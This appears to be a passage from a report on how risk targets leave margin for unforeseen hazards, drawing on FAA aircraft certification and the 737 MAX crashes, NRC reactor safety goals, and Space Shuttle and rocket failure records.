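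An aircraft's total could lie anywhere in this range, and the FAA's guidance does not require anyone to calculate it. The manufacturer shows that each condition meets its own limit, and regulators assumed the hundred conditions so that nobody would have to add them up. Any slack that remains is unplanned and depends on how many conditions the design has and how engineers group them. If they split one condition into two, they double the risk permitted for it without changing the aircraft. A more complex aircraft is likely to have more conditions and therefore less slack, although it probably also has more interactions that nobody has listed.

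The FAA warns that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". A simple calculation shows why. Suppose all aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total. One condition at its limit has about a 5% chance of ever occurring, which fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" as not expected in the life of the whole fleet. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of catastrophic accidents over the fleet's life is five.

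The FAA has kept the values because it considers the safety record of aircraft in service acceptable. That record reflects design rules and engineering judgment as well as the values, so it can't show that one hundred was the right divisor.

### The other 90% of accidents

The 900 units outside the systems budget represent accidents with other causes. The JAA describe the original one per million as covering operational and airframe-related causes, which would include crew mistakes or structural failure. These accidents were already happening when regulators set the target, and the 90% is an estimate of their share. If an unforeseen system failure added 50 units, the total would rise from 1,000 to 1,050.

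Better training or weather forecasts might cut the other accidents from 900 units to 600. Like an unused growth reserve, the 300 units saved would protect passengers against unexpected hazards, but only until a rise in pilot error used them up.

The two budgets are also hard to separate, because many system failures become accidents only if the crew responds badly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If pilots can recognise a failure and the required action does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will respond correctly, which sets the probability of a wrong response to zero in the calculation.

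### Assuming that any part can fail

Aviation's main protection against unforeseen failures is a design rule that requires engineers to assume any single part can fail during any flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit applies in addition to this rule and cannot replace it. The FAA allows an exception only where any experienced person would agree that a failure would not happen, and it forbids using probabilities to make that case.

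The single-failure rule works without a complete list of causes. A speed sensor might fail because of ice, a wiring fault or a defect nobody has seen before, and a second, independent sensor protects against all of them. Engineers only need to know that the sensor exists and what would happen without it. They don't have to estimate the probability of the unseen defect, as they would to set a reserve.

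The protection depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. If one in a hundred failures has a cause that disables both, such as ice, they fail together about once in ten million hours, which would use up the entire systems budget. The FAA therefore treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it expects engineers to look for shared causes such as fire, leaking fluids and maintenance errors.

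The FAA applies its numbers only to "statistically controllable" causes, such as a pump that wears out at a known rate, and not to design errors, which have no such rate. The JAA concluded that analysts cannot assess the number or kind of software errors that remain after testing. Regulators instead control how companies develop software, and the FAA's guidance extends this approach to other complex systems that have too many possible states to test. Developers must check that their requirements are complete and that the design meets them, more rigorously where a malfunction would do more harm. This should reduce the number of errors, but nobody assigns a probability to those that remain.

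The FAA's list of eleven fail-safe techniques includes margins for "any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". These are design margins, such as making a part stronger than its expected load requires. The FAA does not hold back any of the probability target as a reserve for these conditions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, and both involved a hazard that Boeing had listed. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down.

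*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two crashes. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few of these commands. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

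Boeing's hazard assessment had included MCAS mistakenly moving the stabilizer as far as the software could. Boeing rated this hazard "major", two steps below catastrophic. A major condition may have a probability of up to about one in 100,000 per flight hour, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one.

The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it at once. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, switched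 off the electric trim that moves the stabilizer and landed safely, so recovery was possible, but Boeing could not rely on it.

This makes the MCAS failure an underappreciated hazard, like the shuttle's O-rings, and slack in the systems budget would have done little to cover it. If false readings had occurred at the permitted rate of one per 100,000 flight hours and one crew in ten had failed to recover, MCAS alone would have caused one accident per million hours, or 1,000 units. That is ten times the systems budget and equal to the target for all causes.

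The single-failure rule did not prevent the accidents either, even though the FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing's analysis of the trim system, which the FAA released as *Stabilizer trim system* (2022), shows that the European regulation explicitly required that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, while the corresponding US paragraph did not.

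The missing clause probably made little difference. Other US regulations already required safe flight after a single failure in the flight controls, and Boeing concluded in its analysis that the aircraft met both the US and the European requirements. The European clause forbids single failures only where the result is catastrophic, so it did not rule out relying on a single sensor once Boeing had rated the MCAS hazard as major.

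Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that still relied on the crew, who were to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian Airlines pilots did switch it off, but the aircraft stayed out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The trim was apparently switched on again shortly before they crashed, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

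### What the later rules changed

In August 2024 the FAA added the explicit single-failure clause to its main regulation on aircraft systems. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) creates a "hazardous" class between major and catastrophic, with a probability limit of about one in ten million per flight hour. The rule also requires aircraft to give crews information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act.

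The largest change concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a backup is broken half the time and the main part fails no more than twice in a billion hours, the system can meet the one-in-a-billion limit on average, but on half the aircraft's flights a failure of the main part alone would be catastrophic. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they last. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the rule also limits the probability that the hidden one is present.

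Most of this was already normal practice. The FAA expects little extra cost because manufacturers already have to meet closely matching European rules. The advisory group that proposed common criteria for all systems finished its work in 2010, eight years before the Lion Air crash. The guidance that accompanies the rule responds more directly to the 737 MAX and carries out instructions Congress gave in a 2020 law. Manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, and consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all.

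These checks address Boeing's mistake more directly than a reserve would. But an analyst who is satisfied with the answers can still treat the pilots' response as certain. The FAA also kept the one-in-a-billion limit and its derivation from a hundred assumed conditions.

The new checks also happen mainly before an aircraft enters service. Vincent observed in 2021 that no systematic process tested the assumptions in safety assessments throughout an aircraft type's operating life, and proposed using flight data to do so. The Lion Air aircraft's recorder contained relevant evidence before the crash, because the crew on the previous flight had not responded as Boeing assumed.

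## Nuclear power: plant goals stricter than the health goals behind them

In 1986 the NRC set health goals for how low a nuclear plant should keep the risk of death to people living nearby. In practice its staff mostly use two simpler goals for the reactor itself. A plant that only just meets those two goals is expected to pose less risk of death than the health goals allow. This margin could cover some accidents missing from the calculations, although the NRC never set it aside for them.

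### From deaths to damaged reactors

The goals come from a recommendation by the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), a paper from the NRC's senior staff official to its commissioners, quotes the two numerical health objectives. The risk of an early death, caused by a very high dose of radiation soon after an accident, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

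The NRC applies the early-death objective to the average person within a mile of the site boundary and the cancer objective to the average person within ten miles. A 1983 draft used 50 miles for cancer, which would have been more lenient because people far from the plant would receive small doses and lower the average.

The objectives are about 5 early deaths per 10 million people a year and 2 cancer deaths per million. Each is a thousandth of an existing risk, if other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer kills about 2 in 1,000. In its response to public comments on a new reactor rule, the NRC (2026) summarizes a complaint that the basis for the numerical objectives is unclear.

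To check a plant against the health goals directly, an analyst has to model the weather, the evacuation and the health effects of radiation as well as the reactor. Modelling only the reactor is easier, so the NRC typically uses the frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, as a stand-in for the risk of cancer deaths. For early deaths, it uses the frequency of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The goals for these stand-ins are one core damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release per 100,000 years.

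### How much slack the stand-ins leave

At a plant that exactly meets a stand-in goal, the risk to an average neighbour is that goal multiplied by the chance that the neighbour dies if the accident happens. Commonly used values for that chance are 0.03 for early death and 0.004 for cancer.

| | Early death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, per 10 million people a year | 5 | 20 |
| Stand-in goal for each reactor, per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
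| Chance of death given the accident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting risk, per 10 million people a year | 3 | 4 |
| Objective divided by resulting risk | about 1.7 | 5 |
| Equivalent reserve share | 40% | 80% |

The slack depends on these percentages, which are rounded estimates for large reactors of existing types. It would disappear if the chance of early death were 5% instead of 3%, or the chance of cancer were 2% instead of 0.4%. The cancer estimate is probably too high for many core melts, because the containment building around the reactor can hold in most of the radioactive material, as it did at Three Mile Island.

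The early-death figure has less room for error. In *Calculations in Support of a Potential Definition of Large Release*, Hanson, Davis and Mubayi (1994) placed one hypothetical person at the site boundary in each of 16 directions. The wind carries a release towards only one of them, so at most one in 16, or about 6%, would die, except after very large releases in extreme weather. If every large early release killed 6% of the neighbours, a plant that just met the goal would exceed the early-death objective by about a quarter.

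The goals also apply to each reactor separately, while the neighbours of a site with two reactors face the risk from both. Their risk of early death would be 6 in 10 million, which exceeds the objective if the objective covers the whole site. The slack for cancer would shrink from a factor of 5 to 2.5. As with the second gas tank at the chemical plant, adding a reactor can use up slack that looked like a reserve for unknown hazards.

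An unlisted accident could change both the frequency of accidents and the chance of death when one occurs. An earthquake that damaged the reactor and blocked the roads would make a release more likely and an evacuation slower. The early-death risk is the product of the two factors, so if each were 1.5 times as high as assumed, the risk would be 2.25 times as high, which is more than the slack allows.

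### The one-in-a-million guideline

The 1986 policy also proposed a much stricter guideline, which the commissioners asked their staff to examine. The average frequency of a "large release" of radioactive material would have to be less than one in a million per year of reactor operation. The policy did not define a large release.

The staff considered several definitions of a large release. It might be one that caused at least one early death, gave an individual more than a certain dose, or let out a stated fraction of the core's radioactive material by a stated time. They also considered counting any accident in which the core was badly damaged, the reactor's cooling system broke open and the containment failed early.

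Hanson and her or his colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory tried to work out what release would cause one early death within a mile.

Hanson and colleagues took plausible releases and adjusted their size, timing and contents until a computer model predicted exactly one early death. Which releases met this test depended heavily on the evacuation. In one case, people began to leave 1.9 hours after the warning and travelled at about 6 miles per hour. In a slower case, they left after six hours and travelled at 2.5 miles per hour. In a few cases, evacuating early made things worse because people travelled along with the radioactive plume. Hanson and colleagues concluded that many different releases could qualify as large, and that a release that was large at one site would not necessarily be large at another.

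By the time they published, the NRC had already given up on defining a large release. The commissioners ended the work in June 1993, after the staff advised that any definition would make the guideline stricter than the health objectives. If a release gave people within a mile a 3% chance of early death, one release in a million years would put their risk at 0.3 in 10 million a year, about one-seventeenth of the objective. Each release would have to kill half the people within a mile to bring the risk up to the objective.

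The guideline would have been stricter still if it had defined a large release as one that causes a single death. If the site boundary is 0.4 miles from the reactor and the surrounding area has 500 people per square mile, about 2,800 people live within a mile of the boundary. One death among them every million years would make the average individual risk about 1/1,400 of the objective.

In 1998 the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety observed that one large early release per 100,000 years, ten times the frequency in the guideline, was consistent with the early-death objective. Travers recommended deleting the guideline and adopting the committee's figure as a goal. The guideline's figure of one release per million years remained in use as a goal for certifying new reactor designs, which the commissioners had set in 1990.

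### Three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years

The slack is useful only if it is at least as large as the error in the calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that error by comparing the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with what happened afterwards. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate and twice the rate in the NRC's core damage goal.

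Two of the three accidents happened in ways that the study had left out. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, which the study had not considered when it estimated how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions, known as errors of commission, which risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, though they note that some people would call it underappreciated.

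On this classification, the study predicted the frequency of the accidents it listed fairly well, with one known-route accident in about 15,000 reactor-years against a predicted one in 20,000. Most of the fourfold error came from accidents by routes it had not listed, so the reactor record is unusually direct evidence about unknown hazards.

The error looks larger in the early years. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years and ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest that the true risk in 1975 was between 4 and 10 times the calculated one. That corresponds to a reserve of 75% to 90% of the total risk target.

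Three accidents are a small sample, however. Even if the study's prediction had been right for every reactor, there would have been a 4% chance of three or more core melts by 2012. The overall ratio of 4 has a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12. The tenfold ratio is even weaker evidence, because the period it covers was chosen to end just after the second accident. How to count accidents is also a matter of judgment. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because the core melts there had a single cause, but counting three melts there would raise the overall ratio to 6.6.

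A more serious objection is that the study concerned American reactors, and two of the accidents happened abroad. Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that no American utility used. But the discrepancy remains even when only American reactors are counted. They had one core melt in nearly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012, about five times the predicted rate. That one accident could easily have been bad luck, though, since the chance of at least one was about 18% even if the prediction was right.

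Reactors have also improved, partly because of these accidents. After the first 4,000 reactor-years, there was one core melt in about 11,000 reactor-years through the end of 2012, or 1.8 times the predicted rate. By the end of 2025, roughly 400 working reactors had added more than 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which lowers the ratio for the whole record to about 3. The lower figure is appropriate for a mature reactor type whose operators have had decades to learn from surprises. For a new design, the early record is a better guide, even though it contains little data.

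The margin in the cancer objective would cover some of these errors. If a plant's calculated core damage frequency were at the goal but its true frequency were four times as high, its cancer risk would be 16 in 10 million, still below the limit of 20. With a tenfold error, the risk would be 40. The early-death objective has much less margin. If large early releases were four times as frequent as calculated, the risk of early death would be 12 in 10 million, above the objective of 5. The record of core melts can't show whether they are that frequent, because only some core melts lead to a large early release.

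### Slack that the regulator can spend

The core damage goal does more than provide a fivefold reserve for the cancer objective. The 1986 policy also aimed for reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant. If 100 reactors all exactly met the goal, one core would be damaged every century on average. If the NRC relaxed the goal fivefold, the reactors would still meet the cancer objective, but they would average one core damage accident every 20 years.

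Such an accident might kill few people and still leave towns uninhabitable. The health objectives count only deaths, and permanent evacuation reduces deaths but gives up the land. Travers considered a separate goal for contaminated land but recommended against it, noting that the tools for predicting contamination had significant weaknesses. The strict core damage goal therefore provides some protection against losses that the health objectives do not cover. Treating the whole factor of five as a reserve for unlisted accidents counts that protection twice.

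No rule requires the NRC to keep this slack. It could raise the goal for large early releases by two thirds without exceeding the early-death objective, even if nobody had learned anything about unlisted accidents. Replacing the one-in-a-million guideline with a goal ten times looser reduced the slack for early deaths from a factor of about 17 to 1.7. That loss was partly nominal, since the guideline had never had a working definition. Still, the reason for the change was consistency with the health objectives, not better knowledge of what the analyses had missed.

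At a public workshop in 1999, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations, and doubted that current risk assessments were valid. Industry representatives objected that making core damage a fundamental goal would in effect create a new and much more conservative standard. Travers acknowledged that this could happen at most plants and recommended keeping the core damage number as a subsidiary goal. He also described the safety goals as something to strive for, not as limits.

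The slack is therefore an implicit margin, not a reserve like the one in the chemical plant's budget. It can be calculated, unlike the slack in many lake models, but no one set it aside for unknown hazards and no one has to justify using it up. For accidents outside the analysis, the NRC relies more on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that prevent accidents and limit their consequences. A containment building, for example, can hold in radioactive material even if no analyst foresaw how the core would melt.

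### New reactors and the 2026 rules

The NRC's newest licensing rules, known as Part 53, make the margin between plant goals and health goals optional. A 2019 law required the agency to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. According to White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the staff's drafts would have made the health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. The commissioners rejected this and decided that applicants should propose their own measures of risk.

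The NRC announced the final Part 53 rule in March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The rule is an optional alternative to the older rules and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). The legal text (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*) contains no number. It requires an applicant's risk measures to meet objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety.

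One practical reason for this flexibility is that core damage is hard to define for some new designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already a molten salt. The NRC still accepts the health objectives as one way to comply, along with stand-ins where they make sense. But an applicant who uses the health objectives directly loses the margin that the stand-ins provide. A design with a calculated cancer risk of exactly 20 in 10 million would meet the objective with no margin for accidents missing from the calculation, although it would still have to satisfy the defence-in-depth requirements.

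Two industry groups suggested requiring "sufficient margin" between the calculated risk and the objective. The NRC agreed but left the requirement out of the rule. It explained that the margin can help determine how rigorous the analysis must be and which safety features a plant needs. A large calculated margin may therefore justify a simpler analysis. This is reasonable if the margin is real, but a simpler analysis could also miss more accidents. Another commenter quoted a statement from a National Academy of Engineering report that new accident scenarios will always arise. The NRC agreed and pointed to its requirement for a systematic search for accidents.

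Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for not setting a clear standard for what is safe enough. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide on acceptable measures and objectives, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, and invited comments until 21 September.

Other proposals would reduce the caution built into nuclear regulation. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the NRC planned to keep its scientific model of radiation risk but drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". That requirement pushes doses below the legal limits, which creates a margin without anyone having to calculate it.

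A broader proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, responds to a 2025 executive order that directed the agency to focus on "credible, realistic risks". The proposal would sort events that might start an accident by expected frequency. Rarer events would get a less conservative analysis, and applicants could drop some that they show are not credible. They could not drop events that existing regulations specifically address, such as a complete loss of alternating current power.

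Concentrating on likely events can improve safety if engineers spend the time saved on more important ones. Sorting by the starting event also has an advantage over sorting by the whole accident, because Three Mile Island began with an ordinary interruption of the water supply to the steam generators, which would have stayed on any list of likely starting events. But whether a tsunami like the one that flooded Fukushima stays on the list depends on an estimate of how often such waves occur, and an estimate ten times too low could remove it from the analysis.

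## The Space Shuttle: comparing predicted risk with risk seen in hindsight

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. By the end, its analysts had a detailed risk model and three decades of flight experience, so they could estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. Benjamin and colleagues compared those estimates with what a careful analyst could have calculated at the time. Their comparison is the main evidence for setting a numerical margin for missing risk in human spaceflight.

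### Predictions from 1982 to 2010

Benjamin and colleagues list five sets of predictions of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight.

| Year | Basis of the prediction | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach, with more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Risk assessment of launch and landing, covering the propulsion and three orbiter systems | 1 in 131 |
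| 1998 | Similar assessment that did not integrate the parts of the vehicle | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope risk assessments after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the shuttle's latest risk model to estimate, in hindsight, the risk at important points in the programme. The estimate for the first flight was about 1 in 12, so the 1982 prediction was too low by a factor of 80 to 800, and the 1983 prediction by a factor of about three.

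Some people in the programme had been even more optimistic. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper report that managers once put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The same report quotes John Shannon, then the shuttle programme manager, as saying that there had been no way to know the real risk. He was right about the exact figure, but the 1983 estimate was available more than two years before the Challenger accident. Believing that estimate could have closed most of the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 12, without any reserve for unknown hazards.

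The predictions of the 1990s can't be compared with 1 in 12, because NASA had changed the shuttle by then. They were also low partly because they left out risks that were already known. The 1995 assessment didn't cover the days in orbit or most of the orbiter's systems.

### How to isolate the missing risk

An old risk prediction can be wrong because the analyst was careless or looked at only part of the vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much risk a thorough assessment would have missed. Nobody had made one, so they reconstructed what it would have predicted.

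Benjamin and colleagues started with the late full-scope model, which includes what NASA learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Hamlin had already changed the model's inputs to match the shuttle's design at the time of each early flight, then rerun it to get the total risk. The model gave the early shuttle high probabilities of two kinds of accident, a debris strike during ascent and the catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor. To remove the lessons of Challenger and Columbia, Benjamin and colleagues replaced both probabilities with the much lower values that analysts gave these kinds of accident late in the programme. The new total is meant to be the risk that a detailed assessment would have shown before Challenger and Columbia. Dividing the hindsight total by the new total gives the risk multiplier.

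For the first flight, the two substituted probabilities were about 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500, and the total fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, a multiplier of about 3.5. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the multiplier was about 5. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, it was about 3, because NASA had redesigned the booster joints but did not yet appreciate the danger from foam. The conversion formula for the chemical plant gives reserve shares of 71%, 80% and 67% for these multipliers.

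The ratio rose from 3.5 to 5 because NASA had somewhat reduced the risks it understood, while the risks it misjudged had grown. If the total risk before the 25th flight was about 1 in 10, as an early version of the hindsight study estimated, the known part was about 1 in 50. Hamlin points out that risk can increase when a programme gives up safety margin to get more performance.

### Delta, Atlas and Soyuz

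Uncrewed rockets fail often enough for analysts to count the failures directly. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among the systems with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed to reach orbit. Over all launches up to 1999, the failure rate was about 7%, a quarter of the early rate.

For three rocket families, they estimated the early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. The American rocket Atlas had its first ten failures in 19 launches, a rate of 53%. They then divided each early rate into known and missing risk.

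| Rocket family | How it was developed | Early total risk divided by early known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (US) | From the earlier Thor rocket, with unreliable parts replaced | about 1 |
| Atlas (US) | Largely new, under moderately strong time pressure | about 3 |
| Soyuz and Molniya (USSR) | Under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War | about 10 |

A new system can gain a lot from an older one's failures, as Delta did from Thor's. Five of Thor's ten launches in its first year failed, and engineers had found most of the causes by the time Delta flew.

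The division into known and missing risk is much less certain for the early rockets than for the shuttle, because nobody had made a probabilistic risk assessment of those rockets. Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the pattern of failures. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly different early failure rates, some higher and some lower. The ranking of the three families is therefore more believable than the exact ratios.

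### Risk that falls in steps

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total risk of each rocket family and the shuttle:

risk on flight x = initial risk × e^(−0.018x)

With this exponent, the risk halves about every 40 flights (ln 2 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 39). They attribute the similar rates to the programmes' shared policy of trying to eliminate the cause of each failure after it occurred.

Hamlin's results fit this curve poorly. The shuttle's risk fell in steps after particular events. It did not fall appreciably during the first 25 flights, although the curve would have predicted a drop of about a third. The redesign after Challenger then cut the total risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80%, when a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the external tank's foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. The changes after Columbia reduced the risk by about 35%.

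The policy Benjamin and colleagues describe suggests that the difference arises because engineers learn from failures. When a rocket fails on every second launch, engineers get a new cause to fix every few weeks or months, but the shuttle flew 24 times before its first fatal accident in flight. For a system that rarely fails, the number of flights is a poor measure of how much of the missing risk is gone. If NASA had set a margin in 1981 and reduced it in line with the curve, the margin would have been about a third smaller by the Challenger accident, even though the missing risk had grown.

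### The guideline table

Benjamin and colleagues used these cases to derive guidelines for a new system's margin. Each margin is the corresponding risk multiplier minus one. In the table below, "new technology" also includes familiar technology combined in new ways or scaled up beyond the designers' experience, and systems whose parts are so closely linked that a fault can spread quickly.

| Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Main example | Reserve share |
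|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other operating cycles of the same or an equivalent system, and evidence that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle and rockets after 125 flights | 0% |
| about 1 | Mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta | 50% |
| about 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology | Atlas | 67% |
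| about 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, had the improvements made after Columbia been in place from the start | 67% |
| about 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle as it was | 80% |
| up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management, technology well beyond the designers' knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya | 90% |

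They call 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience, and say that the guidelines are not meant to be prescriptive.

Other records give multipliers in the same range, including 4 to 10 for reactors. Some hydro-mechanical devices failed up to 12 times as often early on as they did once mature, and US Army equipment such as helicopters and radar failed up to 6 times as often. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of two in each case to better technology, which leaves multipliers of about 6 and 3. They took that factor from the decline in the shuttle's known risks, so these two multipliers partly depend on the shuttle record.

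Accident investigations give some support to the emphasis on time pressure and management. In *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020) analysed eight mishaps and close calls and found that unrealistic schedules, weak control of technical risks and fragmented organisations were among the nine most frequent causes. The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with a cosmonaut aboard in 1967 even though engineers had identified more than 100 critical problems and three uncrewed flights had failed. The parachutes failed and the cosmonaut died. But Barth and colleagues studied only programmes in which something had gone wrong, so their results can't show how much a rushed schedule multiplies the risk.

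Some of the steps in the table are hard to justify. The conditions for Atlas and for the shuttle differ mainly in whether the time pressure is "moderate" or "significant". Choosing "significant" raises the margin from 2 to 4 and cuts the risk allowed for known hazards from a third of the target to a fifth, so a manager who wants a smaller margin has an incentive to choose "moderate". The margin of 1 based on Delta may be sensible caution, but it is larger than the data imply, because Delta's multiplier of about 1 would mean no margin.

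The lowest step, at which the margin can fall to zero, also needs care. Columbia broke up on the shuttle's 113th flight, only 12 flights before that step could have applied. The guideline requires evidence that the risk has levelled off, and the shuttle should have failed that test because its foam had recently changed, but somebody would have had to recognise that the change mattered.

### Weaknesses in the shuttle estimate

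The shuttle's multipliers measure underappreciated hazards, since both accidents resulted from such hazards. Benjamin and colleagues think the shuttle had few unknown hazards left by its first flight, because much of its technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively.

A near-disaster on the first flight fits this account. When the boosters ignited, a reflected pressure wave buckled a strut supporting a propellant tank in the orbiter. Barth and colleagues report that engineers had expected the wave but greatly underestimated it, because they had checked their models against data from a Tomahawk missile motor, which has a much lower ignition pressure.

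No shuttle crew died in flight from a cause missing from the hazard list, but 135 flights without such a loss are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk from unlisted causes of up to about 1 in 45 per flight. That is nearly as large as the entire known risk on the first flight. The shuttle's record is therefore a fairly good reason to hold a large margin for misjudged hazards, but it provides hardly any information about how much to add for unlisted ones.

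The multipliers also depend on how much risk an analyst in 1981 would have assigned to foam and booster motors. In a shorter conference version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues state that Benjamin made the edits. The late values he used describe a shuttle that NASA had already repaired, and a well-informed analyst might have been more worried about the original design. If that analyst had estimated the combined risk from the two dangers at 1 in 50, instead of the roughly 1 in 580 that the edits imply, the known risk would have been about 1 in 24 and the multiplier for the first flight only 2. An error in the other direction matters much less, because even an analyst who ignored both dangers would have arrived at a multiplier of only 3.8.

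The hindsight total comes from a model. If every early flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 8%. The chance of exactly one loss in the first 25 flights is 20% at a risk of 1 in 10 and 31% at a risk of 1 in 50, so the accident count alone is not enough to conclude that the early risk was five times the known risk. The evidence for the higher figure is what engineers later learned about the joints and the foam. It is good evidence, but the people who interpreted it already knew about the accidents. The model's estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out any hazard that went undetected for 30 years.

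The guidelines apply only if the known risk comes from a full-scope assessment that is consistent with the record of similar systems. A margin of 4 cannot make up for important hazards that an assessment deliberately leaves out.

The Titan IV rocket shows how large the error can be without such an assessment. *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements* (Guarro, 2014) compares the rocket's published design reliability with its flight record. The basic rocket had a predicted failure probability of 0.25% but failed in 2 of 39 missions, about 20 times the predicted rate. With the Centaur upper stage, it had a predicted failure probability of 1.5% but failed in 2 of 16 missions, more than 8 times the predicted rate.

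Those predictions counted random failures of parts and left out errors in design, manufacturing and assembly. In the US launch record from 1957 to early 2011, Guarro found no launch failure known to have been caused by a random part failure, so the predictions covered a risk that contributed almost nothing to the losses. Benjamin and colleagues cite this work to support margins of 9 and above, but the support is weak because their own condition excludes assessments of this kind.

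### What NASA did with the idea

NASA sets two limits on the risk to a crew. The safety threshold is the most risk it will tolerate when a system first flies, and the safety goal is a stricter level that the system should reach with experience. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains that both are supposed to refer to the actual risk, including the part nobody has calculated. But the limits do not explicitly address how to account for that part, so a programme could compare only its calculated risk with the threshold and claim to have met it.

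Dezfuli and colleagues offer a margin as "one possible approach" to closing this gap. NASA would subtract it from the threshold, and the remainder would be the maximum calculated risk allowed for a contractor's design. The margin would shrink as flights and tests revealed problems. The contractor would have to show that its calculated risk is below the limit, and the NASA office above it would have to justify the size of the margin. This division is sensible because a contractor under pressure to meet the limit would not decide how much risk the calculation leaves out.

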